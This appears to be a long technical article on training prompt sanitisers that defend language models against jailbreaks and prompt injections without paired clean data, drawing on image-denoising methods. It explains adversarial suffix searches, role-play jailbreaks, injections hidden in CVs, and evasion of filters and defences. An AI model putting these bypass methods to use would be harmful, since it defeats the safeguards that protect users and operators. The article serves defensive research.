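# Sanitising adversarial and jailbreak prompts without paired clean data

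## The task and where a sanitiser sits

A prompt sanitiser rewrites or trims a prompt, the text given to a large language model, before the model answers it. It aims to neutralise any attack hidden in the prompt while leaving ordinary requests usable. The model that it protects, and that gives the final answer, is called the target model. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 people have shared wordings that get round the refusals. Many sanitisers are themselves small language models. Very few attacks come paired with clean versions, which would be the obvious training data, so researchers have had to find other ways to train sanitisers.

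### What the attacks look like

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides hand-made jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by casting the model as an unscrupulous character or ordering it to begin its answer with a yes. Others put the request into a form that the model can process but that its safety training never covered, such as a cipher or a less common language. Attackers also automate the work. One model drafts a jailbreak, a judge model scores the target model's response, and the drafting model tries again.

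*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people posted, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, in the year to December 2023. They averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts.

An adversarial suffix is a string, often unreadable, that an attacker appends to a request to change the model's behaviour. Nobody composes such a string by hand; it comes out of a search. Let r be the plain request, δ the suffix, and a an agreeing opening such as "Sure, here is". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, give the best-known version of the search, which in these letters is

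minimise over δ: −log p(a | r ⊕ δ)

where ⊕ joins two strings and p is the probability that the model begins its answer with a. The attacker swaps tokens in δ until agreement becomes likely, and counts on the rest of the answer following from the opening. The search needs access to the model's internals, but suffixes found on open models carry over to closed ones. In the original evaluation they succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, both long since superseded.

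A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that the model reads but the user did not write, such as a web page. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the case of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate puts hidden text into a CV, telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of tokens, and nothing in its workings marks the first part as orders and the second as mere data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever close the hole completely. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. The direct kind, in which the main user tries to override the application designer's instructions, overlaps with jailbreaking.)

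Zhou and colleagues note that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user, while injection research assumes a benign user and a malicious third party. A sanitiser therefore works against the user's wishes when it defends against jailbreaks, but on the user's behalf when it defends against injections.

### The task in symbols

Call the incoming prompt x, the sanitiser S and the target model f. The answer y is then

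y = f(S(x))

S has to process every prompt, because nobody knows in advance which ones carry an attack. If x is an attack, f should respond to S(x) as it would have without the trick, which for a jailbreak usually means refusing. If x is harmless, f(S(x)) should be as good an answer as f(x). *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) uses this arrangement with an S that is tiny by current standards, either T5-small or Pythia-410m, in front of target models as large as Llama 3 70B.

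Paired data would consist of examples (x, c), where x is an adversarial prompt and c is its correct clean version. With enough pairs, routine supervised learning can train S by adjusting its parameters to make c the likely output when x is the input. Kaneko and colleagues begin this way, using jailbreaks as x and the harmful requests they were derived from as c. But they regard this only as a warm-up. They argue that the prompts that best balance safety and usefulness are unknown in advance and that unseen prompts have no reference version, so they go on to train S on the target model's responses.

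The attacker's side also fits the notation. A jailbreaker controls the whole of x, and an injector controls only the part that comes from the web page or the CV. NIST grades attackers by knowledge as well, from those with full access to the model's weights down to those who can only send queries. A sanitiser adds a second thing to know about, namely S. Someone who tuned x against f alone has not prepared for S, and Kaneko and colleagues' training jailbreaks are of this kind: the attack methods optimised them against target models with no defence in place. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises against the whole of f(S(x)). This is a much harder test. Zhou and colleagues report a study in which Nasr and co-workers broke all twelve of the jailbreak and injection defences they tried, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had mostly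 put the figure near zero. (The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts after which a judge finds that the target model gave the harmful answer.)

### Four inputs

It helps to have a few concrete prompts to try each method on.

- (A) A disallowed request followed by an unreadable suffix. Any human reader can see where the request stops and the gibberish starts.
- (B) A request for help with mail fraud, wrapped in a detective role-play. The example comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024). The attacker tells the model that it is a detective, asks how one commits mail fraud, and dictates the agreeing words with which the answer must begin.
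- (C) A harmless but odd prompt. A user pastes in an error log full of misspelt words, in two languages at once, and wants to know what went wrong.
- (D) A harmful prompt written from scratch. Someone types out what they want in their own words. No plainer request lies behind it, and there is no wrapping to take off.

Input C is included because it looks so much like A. Kaneko and colleagues observe that jailbreaks conceal their intent in ambiguous, complicated or lengthy text, whereas good harmless prompts are concise and clear. They infer that tidying prompts may improve both safety and usefulness. That is a reasonable hope for A and B, but tidying C could go wrong, because its mess conceals no harmful intent and a sanitiser may remove the line that contains the fault.

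### Why the pairs are missing

Attacks found in real use come without a clean original. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks as finished texts, with at most a tag, a title or a description attached. As a check, three people sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and regular prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The label "jailbreak" is therefore easy to get, but a clean version is harder to get, because people often share a wrapper that works and leave the reader to supply the question. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, point out that some jailbreaks, such as the one that has the model play the user's late grandmother, fit all sorts of malicious instructions. Shen and colleagues had to build their own set of forbidden questions before they could test the jailbreaks. When Li, Ahn and colleagues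 later used the same collection to train a sanitiser, they had language models write the clean versions.

The gap is the same for injections. The recruiter never holds a copy of the CV without the hidden line.

Some attacks never had a clean original. Input D is the plain case. NIST describes a subtler one, Crescendo, in which the attacker leads the model towards a harmful answer through a series of seemingly benign messages, none of which is a corrupted copy of a clean prompt.

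Attacks made for research come closest to supplying pairs, because the people who make them usually start from a plain seed request and so know both that request and the jailbreak built from it. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a model that flags risky prompts, created adversarial training prompts from seed examples by instructing a generating model to revise a simple harmful request using listed strategies. Liu and colleagues formalise the same process as an attack function that takes the original malicious question and randomly returns one of the many adversarial prompts it could produce.

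But the seed of A or B is itself a harmful request. A sanitiser that learns to recover it will pass the target model a plain question about mail fraud and rely on the model to refuse, and it is debatable whether that counts as cleaning. Seeds also exist only for the attack methods that the researchers ran, so Kaneko and colleagues leave the method under test out of the training data each time.

### Sanitising, blocking and retraining

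A detector, such as *Granite Guardian*, reads the prompt and returns a verdict, and the system refuses if the verdict is bad. A sanitiser returns a prompt, which the target model then answers or refuses. NIST lists detection and modification of user input as separate measures, and warns that modification may be expensive or reduce the model's performance.

If a detector misjudges input C, the user sees a harmless request refused (an over-refusal). The user may not notice when a sanitiser mishandles C, because they still get an answer, though to a slightly different question.

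Leaving the decision to the target model also means that sanitising can work no better than that model's own refusals. Shen and colleagues tested Dolly, an early open model, on their forbidden questions with no jailbreak attached, and the average attack success rate was already 0.857, so even a perfect sanitiser would have achieved very little. For the same reason, a sanitiser can only pass D on to the target model, unless its designers train it to do something other than undo disguises.

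Retraining changes f itself: the developer gives the target model further safety training, often on examples of attacks. Kaneko and colleagues decided against it because of the cost and because updates bring side effects such as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. They add that many applications run on models whose insides the application's developer cannot touch. Zhou and colleagues' survey bears this out. Of the 50 defences they assessed, a customer could deploy 20 without the provider's cooperation, and every one of those leaves the provider's model as it is. (They use the phrase "prompt sanitization" for something else, the masking of private details before a prompt goes to the provider.)

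### Three uses of the output

In the formula y = f(S(x)), the sanitiser's output replaces the prompt. Kaneko et al. and Liu et al. both take this approach. Liu et al.'s sanitiser keeps the informative tokens of the prompt and overwrites the rest with a neutral filler, by default a full stop. In their illustration, an unprotected model starts to explain mail fraud in response to input B, but the same model refuses once the prompt has been sanitised. Replacement prevents the target model from receiving whatever S removed, but it also means the model can't recover anything S removed by mistake, which is a problem for C.

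Li and colleagues give the target model both the original prompt and the sanitiser's output, so that y = f(x, S(x)). Their sanitiser extracts a short statement of what the user wants, and the system places it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Their example is also a detective story, though a different one from B. The attacker has the model play a character in a dystopian novel who trades in forbidden goods. The sanitiser keeps only one clause of a long paragraph, the one about devising a plan to sell illegal goods online. The target model then receives a line stating that the user wants such a plan, followed by the user's unaltered paragraph. A harmless user loses nothing if S drops a word, so this is the safest arrangement for C. But the attack also reaches the target model intact. With A, the model still receives the full suffix, and the added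 line has to outweigh it.

The sanitiser's output can also go to a separate model g, which classifies it as safe or unsafe, and never reach the target model. The system computes g(S(x)) and answers with f(x) if the verdict is safe and with a refusal if it is not. Erase-and-check, a defence that both Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues describe, is similar. It deletes stretches of the prompt by rule, has a second model inspect each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. This suits A well, since one of the deletions will remove the whole suffix and expose the request. The method also carries a guarantee for suffixes up to a set length, but the computation it needs grows with that length. Li and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method that uses fewer tokens, say that erase-and-check and a similar defence use ten to a hundred times as many tokens as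 the original prompt. A learned sanitiser in the same position would need one pass instead of many, and its errors on C would matter only if they changed the verdict.

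## What counts as clean text

To train a sanitiser on pairs (x, c), or to judge its output, researchers must first decide what the clean version c should be. They use at least five definitions, often without stating them, and these give different clean versions even for ordinary prompts.

### Five definitions

- *Original text.* The clean version is whatever was there before the attack. If an attacker turned a seed request r into x, then c = r. For a web page with planted instructions, c is the page without them. Kaneko and colleagues use this definition in the supervised stage of their training.
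- *Plain intent.* The clean version is the plainest statement of what the user wants. Li and colleagues train their sanitiser to find the "true intention" of a prompt. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defence that likewise rewrites prompts to expose an intent obscured by role-play, fiction or hypothetical settings.
- *Nearest harmless request.* The clean version is the harmless text that differs least from x. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) gives an example from the cleaning of training data, in which a model has to rephrase each query without its malicious intent and may not refuse.
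- *Probable text.* The clean version is a text close to x that a model of ordinary language rates as likely. The idea comes from image classification, where defenders add random noise to an attacked picture and have a generative model reconstruct a clean one.
- *Correct behaviour.* The clean version is any text on which the target model f behaves correctly. Kaneko and colleagues switch to this definition after the supervised stage. If R(y) is a score for the answer y, their best prompt is the z that maximises the expected value of R(f(z)).

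| | A: disallowed request plus unreadable suffix | B: mail-fraud request in a detective role-play | C: harmless, messy error log in two languages | D: harmful request written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | The request without the suffix | A bare question about mail fraud, if the attacker started from one | The prompt as it stands | No earlier text exists |
| Plain intent | The request without the suffix | The same bare question, unless the user really wants a story | "What went wrong?", perhaps without the line that shows it | The prompt as it stands |
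| Nearest harmless request | Several, none of which the user asked | Several, such as how to spot mail fraud | The prompt as it stands | Several, none of which the user asked |
| Probable text | The request without the suffix | The prompt as it stands, attack included | A tidied log, perhaps without the fault | The prompt as it stands |
| Correct behaviour | Any text that f refuses | Any text that f refuses | Any text that f answers well | Any text that f refuses |

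A is the only attack on which most of the definitions agree. Defining clean text as probable text fails on B because the role-play is fluent English, which a model of ordinary language would not rate as unlikely. The same definition fails on C because error logs are unlikely text even when every character matters.

Defining clean text by correct behaviour always gives an answer, but it gives far too many. Any refused text will do for A, B and D, so a sanitiser could replace every prompt it judged harmful with one fixed request that f always refuses, which would in effect make it a detector. The clean text need not even be readable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for strings that make a model respond as it would to a given ordinary prompt. The search compared the two distributions of outputs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The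 strings it found were gibberish, but they matched the original prompts more closely than the readable reconstructions that GPT-4 wrote from 100 sample outputs. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, cite a case in which several models are more likely to explain how stars form when the prompt is "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than when it is a proper question.

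### Why text classification is easier

People who defend text classifiers can largely avoid defining clean text, because each of their test texts comes with a correct label, such as the topic of a news story. The attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier gets the topic wrong, but the story's topic hasn't changed, so the label still applies. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 for purification, which means removing an adversarial change from an input with a generative model. They had it rewrite the attacked texts and counted a rewrite as a success if the classifier then returned the correct label. Their main prompt even includes the correct label.

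Their own examples show that text can pass this test with the attacker's wording still in it. One story reported that a phishing email had targeted the head of a police fraud squad. The attack turned "fraud squad chief" into "deception battalion massa", and the classifier moved the story from science to world news. The rewritten version still has the scam "targeting their deception battalion massa", but it counts as purified because the classifier put it back under science with 99.4% confidence.

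In another story, US consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs *reversed*. In one rewritten version, they fell because of a significant *increase* in energy costs. The topic is still business, and the classifier assigned that label with 99.9% confidence. But if a user had pasted the story into a chatbot and asked why prices fell, this clean version would have led to a wrong answer.

The closest thing to a label for an open-ended prompt is "harmful" or "harmless". A jailbreak doesn't change that label, which determines whether f should refuse but not what the clean text should be. Many rewrites of C would fit the label "harmless" but omit the fault in the log.

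### The mail-fraud prompt

The clean version of B is something like "How does one commit mail fraud?" under the original-text definition, and usually under the plain-intent one too. This looks worse than the input because removing the detective also removes any excuse for asking. A rater asked which text was more harmful might well pick the sanitised one.

The cleaned prompt is easier to refuse because it is plain and no longer dictates how the answer must begin. Kaneko and colleagues' supervised training aims for such outputs. Scoring a sanitiser's outputs for harmful wording will therefore penalise correct ones, so it is more useful to check how f responds to them.

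The alternative is to rewrite B as a harmless request, such as "How do detectives investigate mail fraud?" or "How can I protect myself against mail fraud?" Nothing in the prompt favours one over the other. The target model will answer either helpfully, which stops the attack, but the user asked neither question. Although this doesn't wrong an attacker, it leaves an honest user whom the sanitiser misread worse off than a refusal would, because they would at least notice a refusal. Rewriting B as the bare request lets f decide whether to answer, where the user can see the decision, instead of hiding it in the sanitiser.

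The instruction in *Be Kind, Rewrite* begins with the statement that an attacker has rewritten the query with harmful content, so it assumes the original was harmless. That assumption may be fair for poisoned training data, where the attacker tampers with other people's examples. In that case, the original text and the nearest harmless request may be much the same. The assumption is false for B and D, whose writers wanted something harmful from the start.

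*Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which is also about cleaning training text, describes a tension between safety and usefulness, in which aggressive methods damage the meaning and cautious ones leave subtle toxicity behind. A good method may do reasonably well on both when the toxicity is in the tone. In B the harm is the content of the request, so a rewrite that removes all of it keeps the detective but removes what he was meant to explain.

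The bare request can also omit legitimate context. In Li and colleagues' dystopian novel example, the extracted clause keeps the plan for selling illegal goods and drops the novel. That is right if the novel was a pretext, but if the user was writing one, the clause leaves out the part that mattered to them. That part remains only in the original prompt, which Li and colleagues also pass on.

### One prompt, several originals

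Without its dictated opening, B is a request that a crime novelist and a fraudster might both type word for word. The novelist's plain intent is to get a convincing scene and the fraudster's is to get a method, but the sanitiser receives the same string from both.

In symbols, let r be the original request and x the prompt that arrives. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | x) ∝ P(x | r) · P(r)

A sanitiser receives only x, so it has to treat everyone who sends x alike. Even the best guess at the original is wrong with probability 1 − max P(r | x), where r ranges over the originals that could have led to x. Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain role-play are writing fiction and 30% want the method. A sanitiser that always returns the fiction writer's version will be wrong 30% of the time, and more training on the text won't help, because the original is not statistically identifiable from the text.

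P(r) depends on the users, so it will differ between a site for fiction writers and an anonymous API, even if the prompts are identical. Information that could settle the matter has to come from outside the prompt, such as from earlier messages or the application's purpose.

Paired data made in the laboratory hides this problem. Every pair in Kaneko and colleagues' supervised stage leads from a jailbreak back to a harmful seed, so the sanitiser never trains on a role-play that began as a harmless idea. Defining clean text by the target model's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either. Their score R is two functions, one that rewards refusals on harmful prompts and one that rewards good answers on harmless prompts. Somebody has to label each prompt as harmful or harmless before R can be applied, and they can't label the novelist's prompt just by reading it.

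Sometimes the text does contain the answer but the sanitiser can't extract it in time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt. A model that runs for long enough can open the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

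Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that may rewrite a prompt as long as its meaning stays the same, and so to sanitisers. The proof uses watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a text that survive a given class of edits. If such a watermark exists, there is a model for which an attacker can write prompts that still work after any efficient filter has made edits of that class. Under the proof's cryptographic assumptions, this rules out a general guarantee that an efficient sanitiser can find a clean version of a prompt for every model while preserving its meaning. It doesn't show that today's chatbots have this weakness, since Ball and colleagues build the models for the purpose and concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived. Replacing the prompt with a short extract might also fall outside the permitted edits.

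Harmlessness is also hard to define. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that whether a text's meaning is permissible can be undecidable, so no algorithm gets every case right. It also describes mosaic prompting, in which an attacker asks for several permissible things and combines the answers into something impermissible. Each prompt is already harmless on its own, so a sanitiser that handles them one at a time has nothing to change.

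### Whether a suffix is noise

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that suffixes may carry features, meaning properties such as an answering style that influence the model's response. Input A may therefore be harder to clean than it looked, because deleting its suffix, which looks like noise, could also remove meaning. The models in the paper are old, since a preprint dates from October 2024.

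Their tool takes N prompts pᵢ with target answers tᵢ and looks for a single suffix e that minimises

(1/N) Σ CrossEntropy(f(pᵢ ⊕ e), tᵢ)

The resulting suffix steers the model towards the features that the target answers share. It can consist of real tokens or of embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into. Vectors give the search more freedom, but they can't be typed into a chat window.

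In the first experiment, all the training data was harmless. The researchers took 1,000 everyday prompts and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers as either poems or numbered points. They extracted a suffix for each style and appended it to 520 harmful requests. In real tokens, the numbered-points suffix had an attack success rate of 67.8% on Llama 2 7B and 88.3% on Mistral 7B, while the poem suffix had rates of 0% and 66.8%. Both sets of answers were equally compliant, so a suffix that encoded only willingness to answer would not explain the difference on Llama 2, and the list format must matter on that model.

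In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues did the reverse. They extracted suffixes from 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then appended them to harmless prompts to see whether the answers changed in some recognisable way. One embedding suffix made the model answer in the style of a BASIC program and another made it repeat itself. Each had the expected effect on somewhat over half of the harmless prompts and an attack success rate of about 90%. The most relevant case for A is a suffix of real tokens that produced bullet points in 78.6% of harmless answers and succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search found this style because harmful answers often consist of step-by-step instructions. However, they looked for suffixes with a visible style and admit that not every suffix had one, so the experiment shows that suffixes can carry a style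 but not that they usually do.

The third experiment used no suffixes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless answers written as numbered points raised its attack success rate from 0% to 72.7%, compared with 4.9% for poems and 0.5% for a random harmless set. Apparently, learning to answer in lists can by itself make a model refuse less often.

A similar effect appears in more recent models. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions in a model's internal state for 1,036 concepts, using stories that contrast each concept with its opposite. They then measured how adding an optimised suffix changed the state just before the answer, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling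 requests in cipher, which is consistent with the suffix being an unreadable string. Pushing the state back along these directions cut Qwen3-8B's mean harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while random directions cut it only to 0.377. In Llama 3.1 8B the score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that such readings are evidence for a concept, not proof, because a neighbouring concept can produce the same reading.

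A suffix could also produce these shifts without carrying much meaning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that, in a small Qwen model, one suffix suppressed the internal refusal signal on harmful requests to near its level on harmless ones. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), the mechanism is shallow, with the suffix dominating the model's attention at the last few tokens before the answer and crowding out the request. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, because a string can both crowd out the request and impose a style.

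Rakotonirina and colleagues' findings suggest that adversarial strings contain a mixture of different kinds of tokens. The team generated and analysed ten-token strings that make a model continue with a given ordinary sentence (so these were not jailbreaks). Roughly a fifth of the tokens could be removed with no effect. Many of the others were fillers that could be replaced by unrelated tokens, and some were keywords loosely connected to the output. The last token was nearly always decisive and often made sense to a human reader.

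Unreadable text can contain a good deal of meaning. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that models could translate back into a given passage, then asked other models questions about the passage. Those models answered 80% of the questions correctly on average when given the garbled version, compared with 98% when given the natural text and 54% when given its words shuffled among stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. Because the search selected for meaning, these results are little guide to how much a typical jailbreak suffix contains.

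Deleting the suffix is still the right way to clean A, since any meaning it carries came from the attacker. But a sanitiser that tries to preserve the meaning while making the wording more probable may leave part of the attack in place, now in ordinary English. Given the bullet-point suffix, for example, a capable rewriter might translate it into "answer in numbered steps" and attach that to the request. The same evidence also counts against treating C's odd strings as meaningless, since a model may be able to interpret them.

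## Learning to denoise without clean targets

Image restoration researchers faced a similar shortage of clean examples and found ways to train without them. A noise-free photograph needs a long exposure, but two quick, grainy shots of a still subject are easy to take. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise2Noise* that a neural network can learn to remove grain by training only on such pairs, with one shot as the input and the other as the target. Related methods need only one noisy copy of each image, or two unpaired collections of text. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the noise, and attacks on language models break most of those assumptions.

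### A noisy copy as the target

Let c be the clean image and let x₁ and x₂ be two noisy copies of it. Noise2Noise trains a denoiser S to minimise the squared error between S(x₁) and x₂, whereas ordinary training would use c as the target.

This works because of a simple property of squared error. When the same input occurs with many different targets, the output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those targets. Training on noisy copies therefore leads towards

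S*(x₁) = E[x₂ | x₁] = E[c | x₁] + E[x₂ − c | x₁]

where E[· | x₁] is the average over everything that can accompany the input x₁. The first term on the right is what training on clean targets would give. The second is the average error in the target, and if it is zero for every input, both kinds of training have the same solution. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, give two conditions that together ensure this. For a given c, the noise in one copy must be independent of the noise in the other, and the noise in the target must average to zero.

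Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is 10 and the noisy targets are 8, 12, 9 and 11. Their mean is 10, so the network learns the right value even though every target was wrong. If the camera reads too high and the targets are 12, 13, 13 and 14, the network learns 13, and more data with the same bias will not correct the error.

In Lehtinen and colleagues' tests on photographs with random noise, a network trained on noisy targets reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.61 decibels (higher is better), against 31.63 for one trained on clean targets. When the total number of exposures was fixed and a clean image took as many as 19 noisy ones, training on 1,000 scenes photographed twice gave better results than training on 100 scenes with clean targets.

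### From pixels to words

Words have no mean. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p for the token that actually occurs. Let q(v) be the share of second copies that have token v at a certain position. The average loss there is

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

and it is smallest when p equals q. S therefore learns how often each token turns up in the second copies, corruption included.

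Noise2Noise is hard to apply to text because errors in words can't cancel out. Readings of 8 and 12 average to the correct value of 10, but wrong words don't average to the right one. In the usual encoding, each token is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, and an average of such lists equals the clean token's list only if every copy contains the clean token. The change of loss isn't the cause, since Tachella and Davies note that the Noise2Noise result extends from squared error to all Bregman divergences, a family that includes the divergence behind cross-entropy.

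The most common token can still be the right one. Suppose the clean word is "explain", the corruption keeps it in 40% of copies, and the other 60% are spread over hundreds of words, none above 1%. S gives "explain" a probability of 0.4, so picking the most probable token recovers it, although sampling from S's probabilities would still produce a wrong word 60% of the time. If the corruption instead puts "narrate" in 45% of the copies, picking the most probable token returns "narrate", however much data there is. This method recovers the clean token only if the corruption keeps it more often than it inserts any one alternative. An attack string that appears in every copy has q = 1, so S learns it as clean text.

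In a similar experiment on images, Lehtinen and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours and trained a network with a loss that favours the most common value. The network showed little bias even with 90% of the pixels replaced, because the true colour, at 10%, was still more common than any other single colour. Absolute error, which favours the median, worked only while more than half of the pixels were intact.

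Errors that follow a fixed pattern can be corrected even when the wrong value is the most common one. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) describes a text classifier with an extra layer that models the labelling errors during training. Removing the layer afterwards leaves a classifier that predicts the clean labels. The layer is a K × K matrix for K labels, which is small for a list of topics, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 2.5 billion entries, and a jailbreak does much more than swap one token for another.

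### Attacks as noise

Noise2Noise trains on pairs of noisy copies of the same signal, but two different jailbroken versions of the same request are hard to obtain. *Analysis and Extension of Noisy-target Training for Unsupervised Target Signal Enhancement* (2025) points out the same difficulty with audio. A scene can be photographed twice, but a second noisy recording of the same sound has to be made from a clean one. Similarly, a researcher who makes two jailbreaks from one seed request already has the clean version under the original-text definition, so Noise2Noise doesn't avoid the need for clean data.

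The closest to a suitable dataset is in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which is about detecting jailbreaks. The paper used GPT-4.1 to put each goal into several new framings, which gave 86,824 pairs of prompts that share a goal. Nobody seems to have trained a sanitiser on these pairs. In theory, S would learn to predict one framing of a goal from another, so its most probable output would be the goal in the most common framing. That would be the bare goal only if bare goals dominated the dataset, but just 983 of its 6,269 prompts are bare, so S would probably turn one jailbreak into another.

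The dataset also has 89,419 pairs that share a framing but differ in their goal. Training on these pairs in the same way would keep the framing, such as role-play, and discard the request, because Noise2Noise treats whatever the copies share as the signal, even if it is the attack.

Copies also have to line up. According to *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025), it is often impractical to obtain two images of a scene that match pixel by pixel. Two rewordings of a request match even less well, and how badly depends on the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) separates wrapper attacks, which leave the request intact inside a longer text, from attacks that rewrite the request, for instance as an appeal to expert authority. If many different wrappers surrounded the same request, the request's own words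 would be the most common ones once the copies were aligned, but a rewriting attack need not keep any of those words. The researchers' own defence, which is of a different kind, also could be trained only on wrapper attacks, because their method needs the request to be present in the prompt.

The way attackers choose their text can also bias the targets. An optimiser pushes every attack in the direction that works, whereas random noise scatters in all directions. The suffix search in the first section aims for the same agreeing opening each time, and an attacker can reuse one successful suffix or role-play on any number of requests. Different suffixes can also share a bias. If Zhao and colleagues are right about why their search settled on bullet points, other searches will tend to do the same. Targets with that bias are like the readings of 12, 13, 13 and 14.

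### Learning from a single copy

Batson and Royer (2019), in *Noise2Self*, do without the second copy. They divide a noisy measurement x into parts and predict each part from the others. For a part J, the output S(x) in J must not depend on the input in J, a property that they call J-invariance. One simple example is a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, leaving out the pixel itself. Without the restriction, S could reach a perfect score by copying its input. With it,

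E‖S(x) − x‖² = E‖S(x) − c‖² + E‖x − c‖²

so the error against the noisy data equals the error against the clean data plus a constant, and minimising one minimises the other. For this to hold, the noise must average to zero, and the noise in J must be independent of the noise everywhere else once c is given. Noise2Noise is the special case in which the two parts are two separate shots.

The textual equivalent is to hide a token, predict it from the rest of the prompt and replace it with the prediction. The weak point of this method is its assumption that the noise in each token is independent of the noise in the others. Moran, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Noisier2Noise* that if neighbouring noise is correlated, the network can predict the noise too and so leaves it in the output. Attacks are full of such correlations, because the optimiser chooses each token of a suffix to work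 with the others, and the sentences of a role-play prompt build on one another.

If S hides the word "detective" in the mail-fraud prompt (input B), it can restore it from the rest of the story. The same is true of nearly every other word in the wrapper, so the attack survives intact. The outcome for the suffix in input A is less certain. A freshly generated string provides little context for predicting a hidden token, so S may well put an ordinary word there and break the attack, but it could complete a suffix from memory if that suffix is common in the training data. The error log in input C might fare worst, since S would replace a rare error code with a more familiar one.

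Hiding a larger part would help if it covered the entire attack, because no correlated tokens would remain visible. But this requires knowing where the attack is.

Noisier2Noise takes another route, which suits correlated noise but requires the defender to know how the noise arises. Write the noisy image as x = c + n. Moran and colleagues draw fresh noise m from the same distribution, form z = x + m, and train a network to predict x from z. The network has no way to tell n and m apart, so its best guess assigns half of the total noise to each. Its output therefore lies halfway between z and the best estimate of the clean image, which gives

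E[c | z] = 2E[x | z] − z

If z is 16 and the network predicts 13, the estimate of c is 10. At a medium noise level, the method reached 31.80 decibels, slightly below Noise2Noise's 32.29.

Someone could try this on text by jailbreaking a prompt that is already a jailbreak and training S to undo the second attack. The correction step has no counterpart for text, because sentences can't be doubled or subtracted from one another. Tachella and Davies add that methods of this family need the exact noise distribution. For jailbreaks, this means the defender must generate attacks just as the attacker does, and a defender who can do that can attack clean requests and get true pairs. Defenders of image classifiers do this. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the winning defence team attacked 20,000 clean images by several methods and trained a denoiser on the results.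 An attacker who knows about the defence can also change methods, which changes the noise distribution.

### Two unmatched collections

A developer may have a set of jailbreaks and a set of clean prompts, but no pairs that match a jailbreak to its clean version. People who work on style transfer (rewriting text in another style) have long had the same problem, because hardly anyone writes the same message both rudely and politely.

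One solution, back-translation, comes from machine translation. It uses a second model A to turn clean prompts into attacks, the reverse of what the sanitiser S does. Running A on a real clean prompt c produces a synthetic attack A(c), which gives S a training pair (A(c), c) with a real target. The improved S can then produce training pairs for A, and training can keep alternating between the two models. However, S learns to undo only what A adds, so if A writes weak jailbreaks, S won't learn to handle real ones.

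The approach remains in use. *RT-SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models for style transfer using round-trip translation of unmatched texts. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, fine-tune a model on synthesised pairs, then train it further with rewards for producing the right style intensity.

Even when the collections are unmatched, choosing the clean one means deciding what counts as clean. If it consists of plain harmful requests, S learns to recover the original text. If it consists of everyday harmless prompts, S learns to make everything look harmless, including B and D.

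Another solution is cycle consistency, introduced for images in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), the paper on CycleGAN. Two classifiers push the outputs of S and A to resemble their respective collections. That alone isn't enough, since S could pair the inputs with clean outputs in any random order and still produce a convincing collection. CycleGAN therefore adds the loss

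E‖A(S(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖S(A(c)) − c‖₁

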